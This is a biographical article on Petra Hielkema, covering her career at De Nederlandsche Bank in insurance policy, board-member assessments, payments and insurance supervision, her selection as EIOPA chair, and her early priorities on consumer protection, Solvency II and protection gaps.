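# Petra Hielkema: her career at De Nederlandsche Bank and as chair of EIOPA

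## The office of EIOPA chair, and Hielkema's education and work before 2007

Petra Hielkema (born 1972) is a Dutch financial supervisor who chairs the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the European Union body in Frankfurt that coordinates the national supervisors of insurers and occupational pension funds. She took the post on 1 September 2021, after fourteen years at De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/834* (2026) gave her a second five-year term, the last that EU law allows, from 1 September 2026. EIOPA's *Management Board* page lists the end of that term as 31 August 2031.

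### EIOPA and the national supervisors

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Commission asked a group led by the former French central banker Jacques de Larosière how Europe should strengthen its financial supervision. The reform that followed created three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs): the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and EIOPA. *Regulation (EU) No 1094/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) established EIOPA, which began work on 1 January 2011 and took over the tasks of CEIOPS, a committee of national supervisors that could only give advice.

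The reform left day-to-day supervision with the national authorities, as the European Union explains on its page about EIOPA. An agency with a staff of 200 could hardly take it over. A Dutch insurer gets its licence from DNB, sends DNB its figures and answers to DNB if its capital runs short. EIOPA is concerned with whether DNB and its counterparts in the other member states apply the same EU rules in the same way. Supervisors call this convergence. Without it, an insurer could settle in the country with the most lenient supervisor and sell its policies in all the others.

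EIOPA drafts technical standards, which fill in the detail of EU insurance and pension law. The European Commission can endorse a draft, sometimes after amending it, and the standard then applies in every member state without national legislation, as DNB (2019) explains. EIOPA also issues guidelines, which a national supervisor may decline to follow but must then give its reasons. It keeps a handbook of good supervisory practice, organises reviews in which supervisors examine each other's work, and mediates when two of them disagree.

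EIOPA's power over individual companies is much narrower. Under Regulation 1094/2010, it can address a decision directly to an insurer only when a national authority has breached EU law, in an emergency, or when national authorities cannot settle a dispute. It may also temporarily ban the sale of a product that could do customers serious financial damage, but only where EU legislation provides for it or in an emergency. It must review any such ban at least every six months. On occupational pensions, EIOPA must also leave national social and labour law untouched.

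### Prudential and conduct supervision

Financial supervisors do two kinds of work, and the difference matters for Hielkema's career. In prudential supervision, they check that a firm has the capital and risk management to meet its obligations. For example, if storms leave a home insurer with twice the claims it expected, the supervisor works out whether the company can still pay all its policyholders, and can order it to raise more capital.

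Conduct supervision checks that a firm treats its customers fairly and sells them suitable products. The same home insurer might be solvent and still sell flood cover to people on the fourth floor, who are unlikely to need it. A supervisor can check for this through mystery shopping, in which people working for it pose as customers and note what the seller recommends. Regulation 1094/2010 makes coordinating such exercises among national authorities one of EIOPA's consumer-protection tasks.

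EIOPA supervises both prudential matters and conduct in insurance and pensions, although DNB's page describes it only as the authority for prudential supervision. The regulation gives EIOPA a leading role in making the consumer market fair and transparent, and EIOPA (2025) reported that its oversight work in 2024 dealt with both prudential and conduct problems, particularly in cross-border business. The Netherlands separates the two more clearly, with DNB handling prudential supervision and the Authority for the Financial Markets handling conduct. Hielkema therefore came from an institution that covers only the prudential side of EIOPA's work.

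The main prudential law for insurers is Solvency II, in force since 2016. It requires an insurer to value its assets and liabilities at market-consistent prices and to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. An insurer that falls below this level must give its supervisor a recovery plan, and one that falls below a second, lower threshold risks losing its licence. The law also sets requirements for risk management and for the competence and integrity of the people in charge, and requires insurers to report regularly to their supervisor and the public. Separate directives cover occupational pension funds and the sale of insurance.

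### The Board of Supervisors and its chair

The Board of Supervisors makes EIOPA's decisions. It consists of EIOPA's chair and the heads of the national supervisors, with one voting member for each member state. The Commission, the other two ESAs and the European Systemic Risk Board send representatives without a vote. The Board adopts EIOPA's draft standards, guidelines, recommendations and opinions, and decides its work programme and budget.

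The chair sets the agenda for these meetings, convenes them, puts items forward for decision and presides. She may call a vote at any time, although the Board is supposed to look for consensus first. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the chair has one vote on them, like each voting member, under a reform that took effect in January 2020. She has no vote on technical standards, guidelines or the budget, which need a qualified majority, the EU's weighted threshold that takes account of population as well as the number of countries. Hielkema can therefore steer the discussion of the standards and guidelines that shape most of an insurer's obligations, but only the national supervisors vote on them.

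She has more formal influence when EIOPA investigates a national supervisor for a suspected breach of EU law. She proposes to the Board an independent panel made up of herself and six other members. Four of the seven have to support a decision. The Board then has eight working days to vote in writing, and the proposal passes unless a simple majority of the voting members objects. If three voting members object to the written procedure, the Board has to discuss the case and decide it by its ordinary procedure.

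The chair also leads the Management Board, which consists of her and six members elected by and from the voting members of the Board of Supervisors. The Management Board proposes the work programme and ensures that EIOPA carries out its tasks. A separate executive director manages the staff and the agency's daily work. The chair's job depends more on persuasion than on command. A biography on the EBA's website describes Gabriel Bernardino, EIOPA's first chair, as responsible for the authority's strategic direction and for representing it before the Council, the Commission and the European Parliament.

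The chair may not take instructions from any government, EU institution or private body, and must publish her meetings with outside interests within two weeks. The regulation requires a hearing in the European Parliament at least once a year, where the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON) questions her. The Council appoints the chair for five years from a shortlist that the Board of Supervisors draws up, once Parliament has confirmed the choice. The Council can extend the term once, after the Board has evaluated the first five years. Removing a chair early requires serious grounds and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

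### The Joint Committee, the ESRB and the IAIS

The chair also sits on other bodies. One is the Joint Committee, where the three ESAs handle matters that overlap their sectors, such as when a bank owns an insurer or a life policy works much like an investment fund. The committee consists mainly of the three ESA chairs, who take turns leading it for a year at a time, and it meets at least every three months. Its subjects include financial conglomerates, investment products for private customers, and cybersecurity.

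The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, such as many insurers holding the same bonds and selling them at the same time, while the ESAs deal with firms, markets and their supervisors. EIOPA supplies the ESRB with information and follows up its warnings. Whoever leads the Joint Committee in a given year is also second vice-chair of the ESRB. *Petra Hielkema*, her official EIOPA biography, lists her as a member of the ESRB's General Board and Steering Committee.

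The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets global standards for insurance supervision. Its members are supervisors from around the world, and it is not part of the EU. Its standards gain legal force only when members write them into their own rules. A seat at the IAIS gives an EIOPA chair some influence over standards that may later become a benchmark in Europe. Hielkema became vice chair of its Executive Committee in December 2024.

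### From Leiden to Central Asia

The fullest account of Hielkema's early career is the CV that the Council put on its website around the time of her first appointment. Nextdeal, a Greek insurance news site, reprinted it. dfv Euro Finance's *Petra Hielkema*, a speaker page for a German finance conference, has the same list with her EIOPA posts added. The two versions agree on every entry before 2007, including the misspelling of Bishkek, so they are evidently copies of one document and don't independently confirm its facts.

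According to this CV, Hielkema took a master's degree in Russian Studies at Leiden University's Institute for Eastern European Law and Russian Studies between 1991 and 1996. *Petra Hielkema*, a short profile in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, confirms the degree and reports that she mentioned it when speaking about how the war in Ukraine affects her.

Her first job after Leiden was as a legal assistant at the American law firm Pepper, Hamilton & Scheetz in Almaty, Kazakhstan, from 1996 to 1997. She then worked in the same city as a senior consultant at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) until 1999. The CV uses that name for the whole period, but PwC was formed only in 1998, when Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand.

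Hielkema then went back to university, taking a European Master in Law and Economics in 2000 and 2001, a joint programme at the University of Hamburg and Erasmus University Rotterdam. Law and economics studies the economic effects of legal rules, such as whether a liability rule makes people more careful, or what a disclosure duty costs and whom it helps. The subject is closer to financial regulation than Russian Studies is, though the CV does not show that she chose it with regulation in mind.

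After this second degree she returned to Central Asia, this time to Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan. From 2001 to 2002 she was a senior expert in the secretariat of the Kyrgyz president's representative for foreign investment. USAID, then the US government's foreign-aid agency, funded the position. It was the first post inside a public body listed on her CV, which doesn't describe the advice she gave or its effect on investment.

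The CV next lists her as a translator and consultant at Hielkema Advies (*advies* is Dutch for advice) in the Netherlands from 2004 to 2005. It gives dates only in whole years and lists no job or course for 2003 or 2006. The shorter biographies don't fill either gap.

Those biographies also describe her years before DNB differently. The one on EIOPA's own site and IAIS's *Petra Hielkema* both mention "several roles" in Central Asia. FBF's *Petra Hielkema*, from the Florence School of Banking and Finance, describes an international career in the oil and gas industry, as does IPE's *Petra Hielkema*, a speaker biography from a European pensions publisher. Much of the wording in these last two is identical, so they probably come from a single text and count as one source.

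The CV fits the Central Asian version better. It lists jobs in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan at a law firm, at a consulting firm and, in investment policy, at a government office. It names no oil or gas company, but it does not list clients or projects either, so she may still have worked on oil and gas matters for one of these employers. Two biographies connect her early career with oil and gas without naming an employer or a date.

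Atlas Magazine's *Petra Hielkema, new Chairperson of EIOPA* (2021), a trade notice from the time of her first appointment, also differs from the CV. It starts her career at PwC in 1997, omitting her year at the law firm. It also leaves out Leiden and describes her as a graduate of Erasmus University and the French business school INSEAD, although the CV lists only a 2015 leadership programme at INSEAD. The CV is more reliable on both points because it gives a date and an institution for each entry and the Council published it for the appointment.

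None of the jobs on the list before 2007 was with an insurer, a pension fund or a financial supervisor. Hielkema was in her mid-thirties when she entered the field in February 2007 as a policy adviser at DNB.

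## Work at De Nederlandsche Bank, 2007 to 2021

Hielkema held five posts in her fourteen years at DNB. She spent about eight years on insurance policy, two on assessing board members and three on payments. She then ran insurance supervision from 2020 until she left for EIOPA.

### Insurance policy, 2007 to 2015

Her first post was in the Insurance and Occupational Pensions Policy Department, where the CV on dfv Euro Finance's site lists her as a senior policy adviser until 2012. Policy staff at a supervisor help write and negotiate the rules. She helped develop the Solvency II directive, according to her EIOPA biography. The EU adopted it in November 2009 and applied it from 2016, so European supervisors were working out its details throughout her time as an adviser. Between 2007 and 2013, she sat on several working groups of CEIOPS and its successor EIOPA. Her biographies don't specify which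 parts of the law she worked on.

In the Dutch Association of Insurers' late 2022 interview, *Petra Hielkema (EIOPA)*, Hielkema recalled when Dutch reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, came under supervision. She had done the preparation, and her senior colleague Joanne Kellermann addressed the companies. As Kellermann began to speak, Hielkema thought that she could stand there too, which she said she had never thought while watching a man.

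She next headed the insurance policy unit, from 2012 according to the CV and from 2013 according to her EIOPA biography. In 2013 she also became an alternate member of EIOPA's Board of Supervisors, standing in for DNB's voting member. She became the Board's chair eight years later. While heading the unit, she also served on the technical and budget committees of the IAIS and managed the programme of its 2014 conference in Amsterdam.

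### Fit and proper assessments, 2015 to 2017

In 2015 Hielkema took the leadership course at INSEAD and became head of DNB's expert centre for fit and proper assessments. New board members of Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds may not start work until DNB has approved them. DNB's brochure for candidates, *U wordt getoetst* ("You are being assessed"), describes the procedure as of July 2017, a few months after she left the centre.

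DNB looks at two things. The first is suitability, meaning whether the candidate has the knowledge, skills and professional behaviour for the particular job, and enough time to do it. This depends on the company and the other board members. DNB assesses an insurer's board member for suitability again if the insurer gives them a different portfolio.

Trustworthiness, in contrast, does not depend on the job, and DNB in principle assesses it only once. DNB asks the conduct supervisor, the public prosecutor and the tax authorities about criminal, financial and regulatory incidents in the candidate's past. Candidates must report such incidents themselves, and DNB takes it seriously if they don't.

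DNB approves some candidates on their paperwork alone, but it usually interviews those proposed for the most important positions, such as chief executive, finance director or chair of the supervisory board. A specialist from the expert centre and one or two of the people who supervise the company conduct the interview. They might ask about the company's weak points, or for an example of when the candidate dared to ask a critical question. If doubts remain, different staff hold a second interview, with a more senior manager present.

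A decision usually takes six to eight weeks. The candidate and the company can respond before a refusal becomes final, and can object and go to court afterwards. The expert centre had considerable power over individual careers, and its judgements had to hold up in court.

Hielkema also chaired the European Central Bank's working group on these assessments from 2015 to 2017. The ECB had taken over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks in late 2014, which gave it the final say on their board members.

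### Payments and market infrastructures, 2017 to 2020

In February 2017 Hielkema became director of payments and market infrastructures, the best documented of her DNB posts because she wrote and spoke about it publicly. The Florence School of Banking and Finance lists her responsibilities as payment and collateral operations, oversight, policy and cyber intelligence. She also took a crisis management course at SECO in Amsterdam in 2017.

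The operational work supported payments between banks. *Visie op Betalen 2018-2021*, DNB's payments strategy, describes DNB as the Dutch operator of TARGET2, the system euro area banks used to settle large payments with each other. DNB also managed the collateral that banks pledge when they borrow from the central bank. Oversight meant checking the systems, companies and products on which Dutch payments and securities trading depend.

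Central counterparties were a growing part of this. A central counterparty stands between the buyer and seller of a security or derivative and absorbs the loss if one of them goes bankrupt. This protects the market when a bank fails but concentrates the risk in one company. DNB was preparing to become the authority that would keep the critical functions of a failing Dutch central counterparty running. From 2018 Hielkema co-chaired an international group on the same problem at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies.

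#### TIBER-NL

Her division also included DNB's Cyber Intelligence Unit and TIBER-NL, a programme of authorised security tests. In these tests, a financial firm hires outside specialists to imitate its most likely attackers, without warning the staff who defend its systems. The firm then plans how to fix the weaknesses the specialists find.

*Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) dates the decision to start the programme to February 2016, a year before Hielkema took over the division. Participation was voluntary, and some people feared that firms would avoid a demanding test if its findings could lead straight to action by their supervisor. DNB therefore placed the test team on its central banking side. The supervisors received a summary of the results and the repair plan, and could read the details at the firm's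 offices. In the United Kingdom, supervisors already ran a similar programme and expected firms to comply.

DNB itself underwent one of the pilot tests in 2017. By October 2019 every institution in the core financial infrastructure had completed a test, and small groups of experts had shared what they learned in confidential meetings. Hielkema and Kleijmeer judge that this trust was worthwhile, citing the firms' willingness to keep spending time and money on the programme. That is good evidence that the firms found the tests useful. But both worked in the division that ran TIBER, and they give no figures on whether the firms became harder to attack.

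The programme spread during her tenure. The ECB launched a European version, modelled on DNB's project, in May 2018. In the Netherlands, the core institutions were to take a second test between 2019 and 2021, and the programme was to expand to several large insurers and pension institutions.

When DNB published the rules in November 2017, Hielkema explained them to the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. According to NL Times' *Dutch financial institutions to be hacked in Netherlands central bank test* (2017), she said that attacks on the sector happened daily and that sharing results would help firms improve faster. The programme was aimed at organised crime rather than at young people hacking for fun, though she added that some attackers now wanted to destabilise the system. She later said that this experience with infrastructure was useful when EIOPA prepared to oversee cloud providers.

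#### Cryptocurrencies and new payment companies

Bitcoin's price had risen sharply in 2017, and Dutch politicians wanted to know how the authorities would respond. At a hearing on the subject, Hielkema said that supervision should begin where people exchange cryptocurrency for real money, as VEB (2018), the Dutch investors' association, reported. At that point someone can check where the money comes from and where it is going. In January 2019 the finance minister sent parliament similar advice from AFM and DNB, the two Dutch financial supervisors, who recommended licences for exchange platforms and for companies that store cryptocurrency for customers.

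She did not regard cryptocurrencies as money. She argued in DutchNews.nl's *Cryptocurrencies are not real money, says Dutch central bank* that money has to work for spending, saving and calculating. People rarely bought things with cryptocurrencies, their value fluctuated too much for saving, and their prices were expressed in ordinary currency. DNB still did not plan to ban them, and was interested in blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind bitcoin. It had built four prototypes in three years, but none were ready for use in the Dutch payment system.

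The same mix of interest and caution appears in a 2018 paper she wrote with Anneke Kosse, a DNB researcher and the lead author of the payments strategy. *Innovative yet robust supervision in a rapidly changing payments landscape* describes how DNB tried to encourage new technology while keeping payments safe. DNB ran an InnovationHub, where companies could ask about the rules, and a regulatory sandbox, which gave them some room to try new products under supervision.

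The paper also discusses the growing number of companies involved in a single payment. According to DNB's strategy, when technology firms and phone companies each take over a step, information about the transaction is scattered among them and fraud becomes harder to spot. A failure at one company can also spread quickly to the others. DNB wanted to map these dependencies, partly by applying machine learning to transaction data from the systems it operated.

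#### The speech of 29 November 2019

Hielkema gave her fullest statement of her views on payments in a speech to financial technology companies at DNB's annual "Fintech Meets the Regulator" event. The speech, *Opening remarks by Petra Hielkema* (Hielkema, 2019), named the three priorities of DNB's 2018–2021 strategy: stimulating innovation, promoting a robust electronic payment infrastructure, and keeping the cash system working well. DNB did not want a cashless society as long as people still needed to pay in cash, and its strategy mentions older people in particular as a group that digital payments could exclude.

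Much of the speech was about PSD2, the EU's revised payment services directive. It lets customers give companies other than their bank access to their payment account, for example so that an app can track their spending or start a payment. The Dutch law took effect on 19 February 2019, and DNB had since licensed companies such as Dyme, which made a savings app. Hielkema said DNB liked innovation but would license only companies that met all the requirements.

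Banks also had to build an interface through which the newcomers could reach customers' accounts, plus a fallback in case it failed. A bank whose interface worked properly could ask for an exemption from the fallback, and DNB had spent months assessing such requests. Many European firms were late in introducing stricter identity checks for online card payments. The European Banking Authority had given them until the end of 2020, and Hielkema warned them against any further delay.

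She acknowledged that demand for these services was limited. DNB's research had found that the vast majority of Dutch consumers did not intend to share their payment data to use them.

Instant payments had gone better. Dutch banks had introduced them that summer, so money could reach the recipient within seconds at any time of day, and Hielkema expected more than a billion such payments a year. She wanted the rest of Europe to follow, so that a European payment method for shops and websites could run on the same infrastructure. This could increase competition and make Europe less dependent on foreign payment companies. She acknowledged that the method would succeed only if consumers and shops gained enough from switching.

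Facebook had announced plans that year for Libra, a stablecoin (a digital coin designed to hold a steady value). Hielkema thought a global stablecoin could make financial services more accessible and international payments more efficient. She also saw risks to financial stability, privacy, competition and consumer protection, as well as risks of money laundering and tax evasion. She wanted authorities to act early and any new regulation to be international, but did not call for a ban. At the time, she was also a member of the Financial Stability Board's working group on stablecoin regulation.

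She was more reserved about central bank digital currency, an electronic form of public money that could supplement or partly replace cash. She said that the decision for the euro area lay with the ECB and that the advantages and disadvantages needed careful thought. DNB had been openly critical in its strategy, warning that such a currency would compete with bank deposits, which would make it more expensive for banks to fund their lending, and that it could speed up a bank run in a crisis. Hielkema repeated neither warning. DNB may have softened its position by then, or she may have kept a welcoming speech short.

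### Insurance supervision, 2020 to 2021

Hielkema told the Dutch Association of Insurers that she had always worked in insurance supervision at DNB, except for four years. By the dates on her CV, the gap was about five years, and her earlier insurance posts were in policy. In 2020 she became director of insurance supervision, the first job on her CV that put her in charge of supervising insurance companies directly.

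The pandemic soon dominated the work. The CV gives no month for her appointment, so she may not yet have been in charge when DNB took its first measures. DNB's *Overzicht COVID-19 maatregelen met impact op banken, verzekeraars en pensioenfondsen* (2021) lists these measures. In March 2020 DNB gave insurers more time to submit their reports. On 2 April DNB and EIOPA asked insurers to stop paying dividends and buying back shares until the effects of the pandemic were clearer, since both reduce the capital available to pay claims. DNB also postponed or cancelled some inspections.

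On 6 July DNB resumed its usual assessment of dividend proposals. DNB said the pandemic's direct impact on insurers had so far been limited, according to Insurance Business' *DNB to allow insurers to restart dividend payments*, but it also supported the European Systemic Risk Board's call for no dividends before the end of the year. An insurer that still wanted to pay one had to show how the pandemic and low interest rates would affect its capital. In December DNB asked insurers to be very cautious about dividends until 30 September 2021.

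In DNB's *Uitkomsten uitvraag niet-financiële risico's 2020*, a survey of risks such as process failures and IT problems, 80% of insurers judged their own operational risks to be under control, up from 65% a year earlier. About 60% said the same of their IT risks, up from 50%.

The most serious case of the period was the bankruptcy of the life insurer Conservatrix, which an Amsterdam court declared on 8 December 2020 at DNB's request. DNB's *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Conservatrix* (2020), a letter to the finance minister from the insurance supervision division, traces the problem to policies with guaranteed returns that the company could not afford. Conservatrix had about 71,000 policies and €800 million in obligations. A new owner took over in 2017 under a plan DNB prepared, and a reinsurance contract with an American insurer in the owner's group helped restore the company's capital.

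Conservatrix fell below its capital requirement in 2019, and its owner refused to add the money it had promised. By the end of the year the insurer was also below the lower minimum threshold, and it failed to recover within the three months the law allowed. In June 2020 DNB held off withdrawing its licence to leave time for a rescue, but the company gave up its search for a buyer in August.

The minister and DNB's supervisory board commissioned an independent evaluation, which the minister presented to parliament after Hielkema had left (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën*, 2021). The evaluation covered the period from the takeover in May 2017, so most of the events it examined took place before she ran the division. In January 2022 the minister told parliament that the report offered good starting points for improving DNB's procedures, according to Officiële bekendmakingen,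 the Dutch government's official publications site.

Little that Hielkema said or signed in this post is public. DNB issued its pandemic measures in the bank's name, and there are no papers or speeches like those from her years in payments. Her own influence is therefore hard to separate from decisions by DNB's board or the European authorities.

### Roles outside DNB

The CV lists more than a dozen outside positions from these years. The table gives the main ones.

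| Years | Role | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 and 2020–2021 | Alternate member, EIOPA Board of Supervisors | Standing in for DNB's voting member |
| 2013–2015 | Member, IAIS Technical Committee | Global standards for insurance supervision |
| 2015–2017 | Chair, ECB Fit & Proper Working Group | Assessment of bank board members |
| 2016–2019 | Supervisory board member, Child and Youth Finance International | Overseeing the organisation that started Global Money Week |
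| 2017–2020 | Member, Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) | Central banks' global standards for payment systems and central counterparties |
| 2017–2020 | Vice-chair, National Forum for Payments | Dutch consultation between providers and users of payment services |
| 2018–2020 | Co-chair, Financial Stability Board cross-border crisis group | Planning for the failure of a central counterparty |
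| 2018–2020 | Member, ECB Market Infrastructures Board | The central banks' shared payment and securities systems |
| 2019–2020 | Member, Financial Stability Board stablecoin group | Regulation of coins such as Libra |
| 2020–2021 | Chair, EIOPA Policy Steering Committee | Guiding EIOPA's policy work |

According to Atlas Magazine, Hielkema began chairing an EIOPA committee in March 2020. She led it for more than a year while still working for DNB, before becoming chair of EIOPA itself. She also completed a programme for future board members at Nyenrode, a Dutch business university, which she had begun in 2018.

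## Selection as EIOPA chair and the first priorities, 2021 to 2022

Gabriel Bernardino's second and last term as EIOPA chair ended on 28 February 2021, before the EU had chosen a successor. The selection timetable had slipped in 2020, the trade publication InsuranceERM reported when he left. Peter Braumüller, EIOPA's vice-chair and the head of insurance and pension supervision at the Austrian Financial Market Authority, stood in until September. The vice-chair carries out the chair's functions in the chair's absence, according to EIOPA's *Peter Braumüller* page.

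### The selection

Under rules in force since January 2020, candidates for EIOPA chair compete in an open selection. The selectors must judge them on merit, knowledge of financial markets and supervisory experience, and must respect the principle of gender balance. The Council of the European Union's *European Insurance and Occupational Pensions (EIOPA)* (2021), a note to the member states' ambassadors, describes the first steps in the selection.

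On 25 March 2021 the Council received a shortlist of three candidates from EIOPA's Board of Supervisors, which had ranked Hielkema first. According to Fontana, in *Petra Hielkema, EU Council's favourite candidate to head EIOPA*, the others were Paolo Cadoni, a head of division at the Bank of England, and Christian Thimann, chief executive of the insurer Athora Germany. Hielkema was the only one of the three working for an EU supervisor. She was also DNB's alternate member on the Board and chaired EIOPA's policy committee. The note gives no reasons for the ranking, so it is unclear how much the Board's familiarity with her helped.

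Portugal, which held the Council's rotating presidency, interviewed all three candidates on 15 April. Six days later it asked the other governments informally about the Board's first choice, and none objected. On 5 May the ambassadors approved a letter informing Irene Tinagli, the chair of ECON, that the Council would appoint Hielkema if Parliament confirmed her.

ECON held its hearing with Hielkema on 10 May. She later recalled telling the members that transition means both challenges and opportunities. The committee backed her by 54 votes to none, with 4 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Petra Hielkema's appointment as head of EIOPA*. The full Parliament approved her on 18 May by 643 votes to 6, with 47 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA)* (2021).

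The Council of the European Union completed the appointment with its *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/879 of 27 May 2021* (2021). EIOPA's notice of 1 September (2021) dates the decision to 26 May, but the legal text and Agence Europe's report, *Petra Hielkema to chair European regulator EIOPA from 1 September* (2021), give 27 May. According to Gangcuangco's *EIOPA gets new chair*, the Council had agreed the September start with EIOPA and DNB. Hielkema became the first woman to chair the authority.

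In her statement on taking office, she named climate change, recovery from the pandemic and digitalisation as huge challenges for society. She thought insurers and pension funds could do much to reduce the risks in all three. She was more specific six weeks later at her first ECON hearing as chair, where her opening statement, *Hearing of the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee of the European Parliament* (Hielkema, 2021), began with consumer protection.

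### Value for money in unit-linked insurance

In unit-linked life insurance, the insurer invests the customer's premiums in funds, and the payout depends on how those funds perform. The customer therefore bears the loss if markets do badly, whereas the insurer bears it under a traditional life policy, which guarantees a return.

Charges matter a great deal in such a product. Suppose the funds earn 4% a year and charges take 3 percentage points of that. After 20 years, €10,000 will have grown to about €12,200, compared with about €21,900 without the charges.

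Hielkema told ECON that not all unit-linked products offered value for money. EIOPA was working on a framework for assessing them that would take into account the needs and objectives of each product's target customers. In December 2021 it issued a supervisory statement on the subject. National supervisors were to look at how insurers set their prices and whether they adequately tested products and regularly reviewed those on sale. EIOPA also encouraged supervisors to publish examples of good and poor practice, to deter insurers from selling bad products.

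When a Hungarian insurance journal asked Hielkema whether a quantitative test would follow, she said EIOPA would first see how these safeguards performed (*Both insurers and supervisors will have to evolve*, 2022). She was not against the products, which she thought could give customers a chance of higher returns if insurers designed them well. The problems she listed were complexity, mis-selling and returns below customers' expectations.

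Hielkema did not think more paperwork would solve these problems, because customers already received so much information before signing a contract that it could confuse them. EIOPA wanted simpler disclosures, with the main points on a digital dashboard and the detail in further layers.

In an interview for the Spanish insurance publisher INESE, Hielkema explained why the issue had become pressing (Perez, 2022). Low interest rates had led insurers to replace guaranteed returns with unit-linked policies. Pensions were similarly shifting from schemes that promise a set income to schemes whose payout depends on investments. Both changes moved risk from companies to their customers, and she concluded that supervisors had to pay more attention to conduct.

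### Solvency II and insurance guarantee schemes

In December 2020, before Hielkema became chair, EIOPA gave the European Commission its opinion on revising Solvency II. The Commission's proposal followed much of that opinion. Hielkema described the review to Perez as an evolution rather than a revolution, but she had two main objections to the proposal.

The first concerned capital. EIOPA agreed that insurers could safely hold somewhat less capital against long-term investments, because an insurer that can keep an asset for decades can wait for its price to recover after a fall. Hielkema worried that the Commission's relief would also reach some medium-term or even short-term investments, which an insurer might have to sell before their price recovered.

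Markus Ferber, a deputy chair of ECON, applied political pressure in the other direction, arguing that regulators were overdoing prudential oversight and neglecting insurers' role as long-term investors. According to Intelligent Insurer's *EU regulators cannot back down on capital requirements or Solvency review*, Hielkema replied at a conference by listing threats to insurers' finances, including inflation, volatile markets and persistently low interest rates.

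Her other objection was that the Commission had left out insurance guarantee schemes, which compensate policyholders when their insurer fails. Some member states had no scheme, and others had schemes with limited cover. An insurer licensed in one EU country can sell in all of them, so customers of the same failed company could receive different compensation depending on the country they lived in. Hielkema wanted the EU to set a minimum standard.

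She told ECON that recent failures had shown the problem, without naming any. Conservatrix had gone bankrupt ten months earlier, when she led insurance supervision at DNB.

A year later she welcomed the Commission's proposed Insurance Recovery and Resolution Directive, on how authorities should handle insurers in serious difficulty, but she wanted guarantee schemes to stay on the agenda.

### EIOPA's limited powers

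Hielkema also warned ECON in October 2021 that EIOPA might identify a problem but be unable to act if nobody resolved it. EIOPA had cooperation platforms for cross-border cases, which bring together an insurer's home supervisor and the supervisors of the countries where it sells. These platforms help supervisors share information and agree on what to do, but they don't give EIOPA the power to step in itself.

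In 2022 EIOPA adopted its first recommendation against a national supervisor for applying EU law incorrectly. In her statement at that year's annual hearing, *Introductory statement at the hearing of the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee* (Hielkema, 2022), Hielkema said that EIOPA had first exhausted all its other tools. The case then went to the Commission, which issued a formal opinion. She complained that the process had taken too long and that EIOPA could take no direct action to protect policyholders in the meantime. She did not name the supervisor.

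Bernardino had faced the same difficulty. InsuranceERM recalled that his attempts to gain supervisory powers had made him unpopular and set EIOPA against its own Board of national supervisors. In his last major speech as chair, he still envisaged EIOPA supervising internationally active insurers. Hielkema made a more modest request, asking legislators to consider updating the supervisory framework. Neither of her ECON statements proposed that EIOPA take over supervising any insurers.

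### Protection gaps in climate, pensions and cyber risk

A protection gap is the part of a loss or need that insurance or savings do not cover. If a flood causes €100 million of damage and insurers pay €30 million, the gap is €70 million. Hielkema told ECON about gaps in three areas and said that closing any of them required good data.

Hielkema called climate change the most immediate challenge. EIOPA was developing a dashboard on natural catastrophes to show where insurance cover was lacking. In December 2021 it also started a pilot exercise with volunteering insurers to find out how their policies could include measures that reduce climate damage, such as rewards for homeowners who install flood barriers, and whether the capital rules treated such policies appropriately.

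Some people did not buy cover that was already available, so EIOPA also studied consumer behaviour. Hielkema argued that prevention could reduce damage and claims, which would help keep insurance affordable as the climate changed.

She told Perez that one in five citizens was not saving enough for retirement. EIOPA had advised on national pension dashboards, which show where savings fall short, and on tracking systems that let people see what pension they have built up. It asked for separate figures for men and women on the dashboards because women's pensions were lower on average. Hielkema pointed out that people who work part-time often think about the lost salary but forget the lost pension.

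She also promoted the pan-European personal pension product (PEPP), a savings product that people can take with them when they move to another member state. It became available in March 2022. Providers disliked its 1% limit on costs, but Hielkema answered that many cheaper products already existed. In a 2021 EIOPA survey, one in five respondents said they were considering offering a PEPP. She asked people to judge its success over a longer period rather than by the number of providers at the launch.

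Insurers sell cover against cyberattacks and can also be attacked themselves. EIOPA had a strategy for cyber insurance. To address attacks on insurers, Hielkema promised to prepare the technical work for the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a proposed EU law on financial firms' IT security.

### From national to European supervision

Hielkema began the job under pandemic restrictions. She told the Dutch Association of Insurers that until March 2022 she and the executive director, Fausto Parente, worked in Frankfurt while most of their colleagues were elsewhere in Europe. She held many of her first meetings online, including some with supervisors, insurers and consumer groups.

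In the same interview she described the move from DNB as both small and large. Much of the work was familiar, particularly Solvency II. Conduct supervision was new to her and took extra effort, so she was still learning it when she made value for money one of her main themes. She had also said on her appointment that she needed to improve her knowledge of pensions.

The larger change was that she no longer spoke for a fairly small member state, as she had as a Dutch supervisor. The Americans, Japanese and Swiss now saw her as speaking for Europe, and every member state paid attention to what she said. She regularly spent two days in a member state to learn about its market and concerns. On these visits she asked to meet the staff who did the daily supervision, which sometimes surprised her hosts.

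Hielkema also took her turn as chair of the Joint Committee in 2022, which made her second vice-chair of the ESRB under Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Stefan Ingves, head of the Swedish central bank. She thought she was very unlikely ever to have to chair an ESRB meeting, but she valued being close to its discussions of the European economy.

Those discussions had become more urgent after Russia invaded Ukraine in February. Insurers and pension funds had invested little in Russia, so the direct effect on them was small. Hielkema was more concerned about inflation and its consequences for households. EIOPA also warned insurers and banks that year about credit protection insurance, which covers loan payments if, for example, the borrower dies, falls ill or loses their job. It had found considerable problems in how banks sold these policies, and threatened supervisory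 measures if the companies did not fix them.

### Diversity on insurers' boards

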